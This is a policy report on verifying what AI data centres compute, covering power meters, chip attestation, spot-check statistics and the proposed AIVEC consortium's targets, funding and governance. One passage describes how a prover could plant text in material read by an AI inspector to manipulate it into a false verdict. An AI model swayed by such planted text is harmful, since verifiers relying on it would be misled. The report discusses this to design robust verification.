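# AI verification consortia and prize competitions: how they could be organised, funded and governed

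## AI verification and the plans to organise its development

AI verification, also called compute verification, means checking what someone does with AI computing power without relying on the owner's word. The computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the claims being checked are usually about what those chips are doing, such as training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one. The field is young, few people work in it, and most of its tools are prototypes or designs. In 2026 several authors proposed organisations to turn these into equipment that companies and governments could install. One of these is the AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which a US government centre and the AI industry would lead jointly.

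### Two rivals and a limit on training

Suppose that an American AI company and a Chinese one agree that for six months neither will train a more capable model, though both may keep selling access to their existing models. Each is safer if both comply, but each would profit from training in secret while the other holds back. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes this incentive to promise compliance and then cheat. Neither company can see inside the other's data centres, and neither would open its own, because the machines hold training data, customers' messages and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

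The prover is the party that has to show what its chips did, and the verifier is the party that checks. In this agreement, each company is both. A workload is a job run on AI chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests (inference). As a verifier, each company wants to learn only whether the other's workloads are all inference.

Other agreements would require checking different claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay from Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives two more examples: that certain machines are running a specific model that has passed agreed safety tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. In every case, the parties would agree on a short list of checkable claims and keep everything else secret.

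The Institute for Progress expects that governments wanting an agreement of this kind today would have to resort to large-scale inspections or to shutting data centres down. The threat of legal action might be enough within one country, but not against a foreign rival. A limit on one dangerous kind of training could then halt everything, including the inference that both sides meant to allow.

### Four families of tools

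Metering devices attach to a data centre's existing equipment and record a few physical quantities, such as power draw. The verifier uses these readings to infer what kind of workload is running, without any sensitive information leaving the building. This is possible because different workloads leave different traces. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, keeps the chips busy and in step with one another, so total power is high and moves in large coordinated peaks. Inference can draw less power, and more evenly. Metering also requires no help from the chipmaker. According to the Institute for Progress, early evidence suggests that telling workloads apart may be trivial as long as nobody tries to hide them. It is still an open question whether meters would work against a prover who does try, which is the case verifiers most need them for. The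 company in the example could shape its training to draw power as inference does, or interfere with the meter. The Institute thinks such disguise may be possible but costly, and suggests enclosures that resist tampering or show signs of it.

Verification can also rely on a mechanism inside the chip. In outline, the chip holds a secret key, takes a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs a statement of the result. The verifier checks the signature and learns which program ran without seeing the data. Modern AI chips can already report some properties of the code they run, and the chipmaker NVIDIA offers a set of such features called Confidential Computing. The Institute wants much more robust versions. These are difficult to build because under an international agreement the party being checked owns the chip and can take it apart at leisure. The improvements would also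 have to come from chip designers and would reach data centres only as new chips replace old ones. And a Chinese verifier would have to trust a signature from an American product, or the reverse.

Spot checks re-run a small sample of the prover's work. The Institute for Progress compares them to tax audits, where the possibility of an audit deters fraud even though nobody examines every receipt. In one version, the prover keeps a record of its jobs, and a network tap, a device on the data centre's cables, takes fingerprints of the traffic so that the prover cannot rewrite the record later. The verifier picks jobs at random. A machine that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results, and the verifier learns only whether they match. If a share *f* of the recorded jobs breaks the agreement and the verifier re-runs *n* recorded jobs, the chance of finding at least one violation is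 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a hypothetical prover that cheats in 1% of its jobs, 300 re-runs give a 95% chance of catching it.

That arithmetic assumes the record is complete, and a cheat would leave the forbidden training out of it. Amodo therefore lists supporting devices that some schemes need: network taps, power monitors, and proofs of secure erasure, which show that a machine's memory holds nothing undeclared. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method that compares a model's outputs with those of a trusted reference run. The pilot is for inference, and one rack is much smaller than a working data centre, let alone all of a country's data centres.

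An AI inspector would be a trusted AI system that reads the prover's sensitive code, logs and data, gives the shortest useful answer (for example, that no breach took place) and then has its memory wiped. It could answer questions that a power meter cannot, such as what a training run is for. But the prover controls the material and could plant text in it that manipulates the inspector into a false answer, which is known as jailbreaking. The Institute for Progress thinks designers may find ways around this, but still expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. In its view, a sound regime would use several methods, not just an inspector, and check whether their results agree.

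The Institute does not call any of these tools mature, and says that most of the promising ones are not yet working prototypes. Much of the evidence about the pilots comes from the people who build them. A test at the start-up Lucid Computing may provide a partial exception. Amodo reports that the company is running verification devices on racks of NVIDIA H100 servers while a government-funded team attacks them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

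Another limit of all four families is that they apply only to data centres the verifier knows about. A company or state with a large hidden site could pass every check at its declared ones. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends that US intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors keep their chips, using sources such as satellite images and supply-chain records.

### Audits with a similar name

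The term "independent verification" is also used differently in AI policy, to mean outside audits of a company's safety practices. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US law that would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire "independent verification organizations". These would assess whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate against catastrophic risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government centre that would co-lead AIVEC, would license the verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluations.

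An auditor of this sort makes broad judgements about a company that has agreed to co-operate or is legally compelled to, whereas a verifier of computing has to establish a narrow fact reliably even when the prover may be a hostile state. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and more than 30 co-authors proposed four levels of assurance for audits. These range from Level 1, which is roughly today's limited outside testing, to Level 4, which is "treaty-grade", or firm enough to support agreements between nations. Auditing and verification meet at Level 4, because an auditor probably could not reach it without tools of the kind described above.

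### From an open letter to a consortium

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for these tools in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They meant development in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

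The experts cited by Fortune (2026) explained that the companies appealed to government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want neutral rules that bind all of them at once, with a way to confirm that the slowdown is real. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, favours verification but does not fully accept this argument. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), he notes that a slowdown by the United States, or even by one US developer, could slow AI development considerably, and that it may be sensible for a developer who wants time for better safeguards to slow down without any agreement. Verification would then matter more for a lasting arrangement that includes China than for a first step.

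The Institute for Progress published its report on 6 August, nine days after the letter. In it, Fist and colleagues found empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but thought the claims that this would be dangerous and that an option to slow down is a good response rested more on qualitative argument. They also found "pacing" too vague. Their version would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, if a company crossed one, move people and chips towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. From this they derived 23 recommendations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that these were chosen to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely.

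Six of the 23 concern verification, and AIVEC is the centre of that group. It would be a public-private partnership of government, the AI industry and philanthropy, and the Institute for Progress gives it eight tasks:

1. decide which properties of workloads the members want to verify, and by when
2. draw up a roadmap for the technologies and keep them on schedule
3. make direct grants to technical teams
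4. co-ordinate the creation of hardware testbeds, clusters of real AI machines on which teams can try out verification devices and try to break them
5. launch prize competitions
6. fund and co-ordinate data centres that can run inference in a verifiable way
7. advise the US government on policy and give the leading AI companies a forum for discussing verification
8. inform US diplomacy on possible international agreements

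Most of this wide remit is research management, which a foundation or a laboratory could do, but the last two tasks would make AIVEC an adviser to one side in any future negotiation. The Institute leaves AIVEC's structure open and says it could begin as a purely philanthropic project. It also recommends separate research programmes at two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, because it thinks the urgency justifies several efforts at once. Milton would instead start with a verification team in the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

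### The case for a co-ordinating body

The Institute for Progress bases its argument on the claim that no organisation has a mandate to make sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. AI companies and chip designers know the hardware, governments know what an agreement would have to cover, and the work is too far from a saleable product for industry to fund it unprompted. Amodo, an engineering firm building such tools, gives some support to this view. It says that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, because some tools serve several purposes and others fit only one. Its need to guess at the specification without that guidance is good evidence that somebody should be writing one.

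The other argument is that the field is small. The Institute says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Milton estimates that about 15 full-time engineers are spread over fewer than a dozen projects, and that fewer than three research projects have more than five full-time staff.

Neither source explains its method, but the two figures probably measure different things and so could both be right. The Institute counts people working on the subject, which can include part-time researchers and others who build no hardware. Milton counts only full-time engineers. His estimate of the money spent so far covers only technical work aimed at international co-ordination, and he may have limited his count of engineers in the same way, which would exclude people who develop similar methods for commercial security.

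*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a much larger number. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the workshop, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May to discuss confidential computing, re-running of workloads, sensors and related methods. Attending for a day shows interest but doesn't mean that someone has a job in the field, and the workshop took place alongside a large computer security conference, which made it easy for people from neighbouring specialities to attend. Still, the attendance suggests that the field could recruit quickly if somebody paid for the posts.

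These counts also need some care because Milton sells what he recommends, as he says openly. The Institute thanks him for comments on its report, so the two estimates may not be fully independent. But even if the true numbers were twice as high, the field would be very small for a technology that might have to work in every large AI data centre.

It is less clear that the field's small size justifies a consortium. Fifteen engineers can co-ordinate without a formal body. Their most obvious needs are colleagues, money and machines, all of which a funder could supply through ordinary grants. Milton blames a first-mover problem and a bystander effect: researchers from industry and universities called for such tools as early as 2020, AI companies have since endorsed the idea, and each has waited for someone else to begin. If he is right, the remedy is one committed actor, whatever its form. The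 stronger argument for a joint body is that it could provide things no single grant-maker can, chiefly an agreed list of targets and access to hardware and knowledge that belong to competing companies.

### Where the plan stands

AIVEC remains a proposal. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had founded or funded it or that a government had taken it up, though private talks could be under way.

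The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, already has a consortium with a similar name, the AI Consortium, which is easy to confuse with the proposed one. NIST has reorganised it into six task groups, which are to develop ways of measuring and testing AI systems. One group has "verification" in its title, but the word there refers to checking whether a system meets its design requirements and is unrelated to treaties or rival data centres. NIST planned to resume the consortium's activities in August 2026, the same month the Institute for Progress published its report, but the timing is not evidence that the government had adopted the Institute's idea.

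Since then, Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats have won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, and President Trump strongly opposes both binding AI rules and pacing the frontier. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so it would need at least the White House's tolerance to lead AIVEC, whose best-known purpose is to make a slowdown possible. The Institute for Progress offers a justification that does not depend on slowing anything: AI companies could use the same tools to prove to one another that they keep certain dangerous biological data out of their training, a precaution that may be too costly for any of them to take alone.

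## Deciding what the consortium must deliver

AIVEC would first have to decide what its members want to be able to verify, and by when. Engineers cannot design a system to verify a political goal such as "Neither side trains a more capable model for six months", because it doesn't specify which chips the rule covers, how much training counts, who might cheat, or how often a check may give the wrong answer.

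### What a target has to contain

A target starts with a claim that somebody can check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, separates the rules that parties accept from the institutions and the technical mechanisms that enforce them. If the rule limits computing power, the agreement has to set a threshold, either as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and name the types of chip that count towards it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, draw the line at the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They divide the verifier's job into four parts:

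- confirming that declared jobs ran as described
- confirming that declared jobs obey the rule
- confirming that known data centres did nothing else
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips

Someone trying to cheat would attack the weakest of these parts, so whoever sets a target should state which part it serves and who is responsible for the rest.

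The next element is the attacker. Baker and colleagues assume that a state may act together with its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud firms and AI companies. Verifiers then can't rely on the usual sources of assurance, such as a manufacturer's signature or a cloud firm's logs. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this threat differed from the ones they normally plan for. A company cheating without its government's help is a much weaker opponent, so a tool that stops it may be good enough for a domestic agreement but useless for an international one.

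Limits on leakage can be stated in bits or bytes. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could give away an algorithm or some training data, so the limit has to cover the number of answers as well as the size of each. The limit on slowdown is the share of useful output that the data centre may lose. Some measures have a negligible effect, such as storing users' data for later checks, which Baker and colleagues estimate adds about 0.01% or less to the time and cost of inference.

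What the consortium must deliver depends on when the tool must be ready to install and how soon after a violation the verifier must know about it. Learning of a violation in month seven is of little use if the agreement lasts six months. Checking more often shortens the delay, but the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification for one component, a gateway that takes digital fingerprints of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway must capture all of that traffic, stop the prover from smuggling out significant amounts of data, and give the verifier only fingerprints. It must also work at sites with 100,000 chips or more and handle millions of data packets a second with little delay. The specification does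 not cover hidden data centres, secret transmitters inside the building, or whether a recorded job obeys the rule. These exclusions are as useful to a funder as the requirements, because they show what other projects must supply.

### How a spot check can go wrong

In the earlier spot-check example, suppose an illustrative 1% of the jobs in a prover's monthly record are false entries that list inference when the prover ran forbidden training instead. Re-running 300 jobs chosen at random would have a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one false entry. For a large record, this chance depends on the number of jobs re-run and hardly at all on the length of the record.

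Whether 95% is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is about how customers can check a company that trains or runs a model for them. In one example, the company tampers with 10% of 1,000 blocks of computation, and a customer who samples ten blocks has about a 65% chance of noticing. The paper describes such odds as a powerful deterrent, because a single detection would permanently destroy trust in the company. But a state might accept those odds if it expected one successful violation to give it a decisive lead.

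Honest jobs also sometimes fail to reproduce. If 0.1% of them do, 300 re-runs of an honest record have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of producing at least one mismatch. Over six monthly inspections, the chance rises to 83%. A verifier that treated every mismatch as a breach would probably accuse an honest rival before the agreement ended.

Requiring two mismatches before raising an alarm cuts the monthly false-alarm rate to about 4%, but detection falls to 80%. Getting back to 95% takes about 475 re-runs, which raises the false-alarm rate to 8%. Requiring three mismatches and doing 630 re-runs lowers it to about 3%. The alternative is to make honest jobs more reproducible. If only one in 30,000 failed to match when re-run, the verifier could keep raising an alarm at a single mismatch and doing 300 re-runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

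The size of the violation matters too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of a record's entries are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. But if honest jobs also fail 0.1% of checks, an honest record would produce at least one mismatch just as often, so the verifier could learn almost nothing from a single mismatch.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a mismatch, because two honest runs of an AI system can give slightly different results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) found that, for workflows that combine several AI steps, a single tolerance had to be wide enough for the noisiest job, which made it far too wide for most. The tolerance was 0.608 on the paper's scale, while honest re-runs differed by a median of 0.088. A separate tolerance for each job, based on several re-runs, was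 tighter but still caught only 19 or 20 of 29 attacks on one test set, though it caught 13 of 14 on another. If a re-run exposes a false entry only two times in three, the 95% in the example drops to 87%.

Engineers can reduce this variation at its source. Baker and colleagues list six causes of irreproducible inference and a remedy for each. The remedies include recording the random numbers used, re-running whole batches of requests together, and using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer in any order. Some remedies would constrain how the prover runs its business. The target should therefore state whether the prover must make its jobs reproducible or the verifier must tolerate the variation.

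### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that every job is in the record, and power meters alone cannot confirm this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a power reading fails to rule out, using measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips and assuming a perfect meter. The upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which can exceed one because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. They also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most restrictive set of additional checks, including re-running declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

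Even that could be too much, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.059 of capacity is the work of 5,900 chips, which is within the range Baker and colleagues call large-scale. The bound is deliberately cautious and may overstate what a cheat could achieve in practice. Still, a verifier that relied on it could not certify that such a site had done no undeclared large-scale training.

The sampling must also be random and unpredictable to the prover. If the prover learned which jobs the verifier would pick before fixing its record, it could record those jobs accurately while falsifying others. One safeguard is to fingerprint the whole record before the verifier chooses.

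Even then, random sampling is weak against some forgeries. A prover could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one run. Nearly every piece would reproduce correctly, and a random sample would probably miss the few joins, where the only errors would be. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment with methods that need little compute. Unintentional errors may also cluster, for example when one machine is faulty, and then the simple formula gives the wrong false-alarm rate.

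Finally, a re-run shows only that an entry is true. If the prover openly recorded a forbidden training job, the re-run would still match the entry, so somebody has to check separately whether the recorded jobs are allowed.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens next. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification and rising through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown. A 26% chance of having to answer a question may be tolerable, but a 26% chance of a shutdown is not. The target therefore needs a separate false-alarm limit for each serious response. A full target for the six-month agreement might look like this, with every figure illustrative:

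| Part of the target | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to June 2029, all declared sites with over 1,000 AI chips ran only inference, using models on an agreed list |
| Attacker | A state working with its chipmakers, cloud firms and AI companies, with full access to its own data centres |
| Detection | At least a 95% chance each month of finding false entries that make up 1% of jobs |
| False alarms | At most a 1% chance each month that an honest prover faces a focused investigation |
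| Leakage | One yes-or-no answer per site per month, unless an investigation begins |
| Slowdown | At most a 2% loss of inference output |
| Dates | Ready to install by December 2028; each monthly check finished within 14 days |

### Choosing the order of research

Baker and colleagues organise the research around six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide evidence of compliance independently. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

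Their list of open problems covers only the technical layers. Chips need security features that outsiders have thoroughly examined, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. For network taps, the main unsolved problem is proving from the captured data that a cluster ran only the job its owner described. Sensors need better models of how much power a job should use, tests for code and data written to fool a re-run, and tamper-resistant enclosures. Network taps and sensors would also need small computing clusters that both sides trust to analyse the evidence without leaking it.

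They propose doing the work in this order:

1. initial development and pilot programmes
2. world-class red-teaming (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), for example through an international NIST competition or by intelligence agencies
3. manufacture and adoption

The best attackers and the large manufacturers have little time to spare, so neither should spend it on designs that are not ready. Others can still attack designs during the pilot stage. The Institute for Progress wants teams to break components on testbeds while they are still prototyping, which would remove the obvious flaws before an intelligence agency gets involved.

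Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, have a shorter list. One scheme they consider workable needs two things: simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse secret material without revealing it. They designed their proposals to work under four pessimistic assumptions:

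- developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms quickly raise what a given amount of computing can achieve
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- treaties may have to cover that secret work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) first discuss how to find AI chips, then how to show that known chips are not doing a large training run and that tests of a model's abilities were run on the right model. The projects they want to start early include securing model weights against theft, tracking chips and their supply chain, and developing chips that can only do inference. They also favour secure processors that sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. They think one version could be designed and tested in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

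All three agendas include a computing facility that rival parties trust, which makes it a strong candidate for early funding. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report as well as his own. But there is also a technical reason to expect agreement, since re-running secret jobs requires a machine whose results the verifier trusts and which the prover trusts not to leak.

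They differ most over which work is most urgent. Tracking chips is a form of adoption, which would put it last in the RAND sequence, but every chip sold without a record makes a later count harder. AIVEC could sensibly follow the RAND order for new devices and start tracking chips immediately, although tracking would be more a job for export officials and intelligence agencies than for a research consortium.

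### Deliverables and their tests

Each research need can become a deliverable with a pass-or-fail test. The tests below are illustrative, and a real consortium would have to negotiate the figures.

| Deliverable | Passes only if |
|---|---|
| Written target | Reviewers from two rival companies, working separately, sort the same 100 sample jobs into allowed and forbidden without disagreeing |
| Traffic recorder | It captures all traffic at a working site for 30 days, and attackers who control the site cannot send out more hidden data than the agreed limit |
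| Trusted re-run cluster | Both sides accept it after examining parts they chose at random, and no more than one honest job in 30,000 fails to reproduce |
| Checks for forged records | They raise an alarm in 59 out of 59 trial inspections of records with planted forgeries, including spliced training runs |
| Compute accounting | Attackers who choose their own schedule cannot hide more than 1% of the site's capacity |
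| Tamper-evident enclosure | An outside team with ten units and six months cannot open one without inspectors noticing |
| Inspection handbook | Inspectors on a trial visit find every chip and cable that the host has left off its declaration, without seeing protected material |
| Complete system | All the parts run together at a working site for three months within the limits on leakage and slowdown |

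The number 59 is used because a tool with a true detection rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of 59 successes in a row. Low false-alarm rates take much longer to prove. To show with similar confidence that fewer than one honest job in 30,000 fails, testers would need about 90,000 re-runs without a mismatch. These figures apply only to the kinds of forgery that the testers tried, so a new attack could defeat a tool with a perfect score.

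A working demonstration is not a deployable tool, partly because demonstrations usually take place on the builder's own machines, with a co-operative operator and only the kinds of cheating that the builder thought of. For example, a power meter that easily sorts honest workloads may still miss a great deal of computing when the prover controls the schedule. Kimpson and colleagues' result shows how much a co-operative test can leave out, but they measured the amount of hidden work and not its type, so it does not settle whether a meter could recognise disguised training.

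Scale is another reason. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A working regime would also need guards or sensors to stop traffic from bypassing the gateway, storage for everything it fingerprints, and a trusted facility for the re-runs. The factory would have to make thousands of identical units, and both governments would need a way to confirm that none had been altered. The Institute for Progress also wants a pilot site because it accepts that testbeds and prizes may not show whether the parts fit together in a working data centre at an acceptable cost.

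### Disagreements about what is feasible

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable over the same period, and expect only limited progress on verifying agreements about AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect determined provers to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Both groups are judging systems that do not yet exist. Kimpson and colleagues' measurements are firmer evidence, but they cover only one chip model and one kind of sensor. They weaken the case for relying on power meters alone but do not refute the larger forecast.

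Narrower rules are easier to verify. Checking a limit on the number of chips a country owns requires confidence that none are hidden, but no knowledge of what the chips do. Checking that a company runs the model it says it runs requires examining only declared jobs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appeared technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful, whereas evidence about training was a direction for future research. A consortium that wanted an early success would therefore start with model identity, but this would do little for a pacing agreement, which has to limit training.

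Rules about purpose are the hardest to verify. One of the Institute for Progress's example rules would allow reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only if it aims to make a model's behaviour better match human intentions. The Institute says this may be impossible to verify in principle. Baker and colleagues' methods apply to rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, and the purpose of training is not one of these. For example, a training run that teaches a model to find flaws in software could help defenders, attackers or the company's next research project.

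If an AI inspector had to approve each run, the claim to verify would become "the inspector approved this run". A verifier could check that, but would still be uncertain whether the inspector had judged correctly.

This is a serious difficulty for the Institute's version of pacing, which relies partly on moving resources into safety research. A verifier might recognise inference, but safety research can look just like the work it is meant to replace. Unless governments can define the permitted research by the amount of computing, or by a list of approved models, data and code, AIVEC could meet all its technical targets and still be unable to support the policy that inspired it. The Institute would have AIVEC ask companies and governments early on which agreements they might want. AIVEC should also ask them whether they would accept a cruder rule that a verifier can check.

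The consortium may not need to build so much technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace methods that are not ready. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras, and they could also check the wiring. In one arrangement, chips would be wired in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team.

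The objection is strong for locating chips, checking seals and limiting connections. It is weaker for finding out what a chip is computing, because an inspector cannot see that by looking at the hardware, and letting the inspector read the code would expose secrets the prover wants to protect. Governments would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to sites that do military work. If training can be spread over many small data centres, the number of visits also becomes a problem. Scher and Thiergart themselves assume substantial political will and say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

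The balance between inspectors and devices depends largely on the target date. For an agreement within a year or two, trained inspectors and an agreed handbook would probably be more useful than most prototypes. If there are five years to prepare, devices could make inspections less frequent and less intrusive. In either case, AIVEC should fund a proposed device only if it would be cheaper, faster, more reliable or less revealing than a visit by an inspector.

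## Choosing a legal form and a leader

The legal form of the organisation responsible for meeting the targets affects who chooses the projects, who employs the engineers, how soon work can start and whether AI companies will share their hardware. The proposals so far use six forms: a consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry, a philanthropic project under one manager, a non-profit research organisation with a single goal, a project in a US national laboratory, a team inside UK AISI, and a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

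### A consortium with CAISI as co-leader

CAISI and the AI industry would lead AIVEC jointly, but the Institute for Progress does not say how they would divide votes or settle a disagreement. AIVEC would make grants to technical teams, so most of the engineers would presumably work for companies, universities and non-profits. The proposal has no closing date.

The main advantage of having companies help to run a consortium is that they have more reason to lend it servers and explain how their data centres work. The consortium could also open fairly quickly. NIST announced its existing AI consortium in November 2023 and dates the start of its work to January 2024, although AIVEC would probably need longer to negotiate the loan of expensive hardware.

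The Institute accepts that philanthropists could set up AIVEC alone, but thinks that US government involvement will probably be crucial, for three reasons:

- the leading AI companies may not collaborate closely unless the government leads
- the government can say which verification targets an international agreement would need
- official participation from the start would build confidence that the technology is viable

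Recent events give some support to the point about collaboration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The government can clearly bring rivals together and get them to agree to dates for specific steps.

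But the White House's task force did this, and CAISI has much less authority. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the government's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it. In April the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A consortium that depended on CAISI could lose its co-leader, or its permission to publish, just as suddenly.

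CAISI does have working relationships with the companies. In May it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). But testing a model is much less intrusive than attaching devices to a company's data centre, so these agreements do not show that CAISI could get the access AIVEC would need.

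Private organisers can also get companies to attend workshops. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes one initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, where about 40 people, including company representatives, spent several days on plans for verification. This is only weak evidence that a private body could manage without government, because sending someone to a workshop commits a company to far less than lending a cluster of machines.

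The claim about targets is stronger, since only governments know what they would sign. But AIVEC could learn this by talking regularly to negotiators, without a government office as co-leader. CAISI might not be the best source, because it is a technical centre and would have to get the government's negotiating aims from the White House.

Official participation might well reassure American companies and donors about the technology. The Institute concedes that it could reduce trust in the technology abroad, but considers a fast start more important than international support. Speed is also a reason to start privately, because a donor can hire an engineer without waiting for an agency's lawyers or for the White House to change its mind.

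CAISI would need more people too. The Institute wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has recommended a staff of 184. According to Transformer, UK AISI already has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Together, the three reasons make a good case for involving the US government at some stage, but a weaker one for making CAISI a co-leader from the start.

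### Private forms

The Institute calls its alternative the "general manager" model. One person takes responsibility for the whole problem and can use whatever works, such as grants, contracts or a new organisation. The manager makes the decisions and answers to the donors, while the engineers work for the teams that receive the money. Work could begin as soon as a donor hired somebody suitable. The manager would have no special access to companies or secret intelligence, and would have to buy or borrow hardware. The project would end when the donors stopped paying, which could be before the tools were ready. It would also rely heavily on one person, so the donors should know who would replace the manager.

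A focused research organisation is usually a non-profit that employs its own engineers to solve one technical problem within a fixed time. Its chief executive decides how to reach the goal and answers to a board. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose using this form or a DARPA-style programme, with around $30 million over three years, to develop a small "guarantee processor" that would be attached to each AI chip. It could check claims about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into training a model, and block forbidden uses. A sealed enclosure would wipe any secrets and disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

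The team would spend the three years taking this to level 5 or 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where a prototype works in realistic conditions but is not ready for manufacture. Chip designers and operators of large data centres would then complete the design and adopt it, using open specifications. Ammann and Dalrymple want the research done in public so that outsiders can find weaknesses and come to trust the result.

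They think a DARPA-style programme can pay separate teams to pursue competing ideas at once, whereas a focused research organisation can move faster because everyone works on one design. They reject the more usual scattered academic grants, which they expect to produce slow progress with little relevance to the newest hardware.

A $30 million budget would make this one of the largest projects in the field. If a third went on equipment and each engineer cost an illustrative $300,000 a year, the rest would pay for about 22 engineers for three years. Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers in the whole field, so the organisation would have to recruit mostly from chip design and computer security. Assembling a team might take several months, even if the legal paperwork took only weeks.

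The handover to companies is the riskiest part of the plan. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no existing company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build the technology, yet companies would have to finish it and put it into their chips. They think a working design would attract some commercial demand, because AI developers, cloud firms and customers all want trustworthy claims about models. They compare it to the odometer, which helped the used-car market by showing buyers how far a car had travelled. That is plausible for checking which model a customer is using, but there is less commercial demand for proof that a company has obeyed a limit on training. A founder should therefore involve at least one chip designer before the money runs out, and preferably before much of it is spent.

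### Homes inside government

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests a verification project in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, preferably Sandia, which already lists remote sensing and verification among its research priorities. She wrote the plan for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task). The government has not done so, but a laboratory could take on the project anyway.

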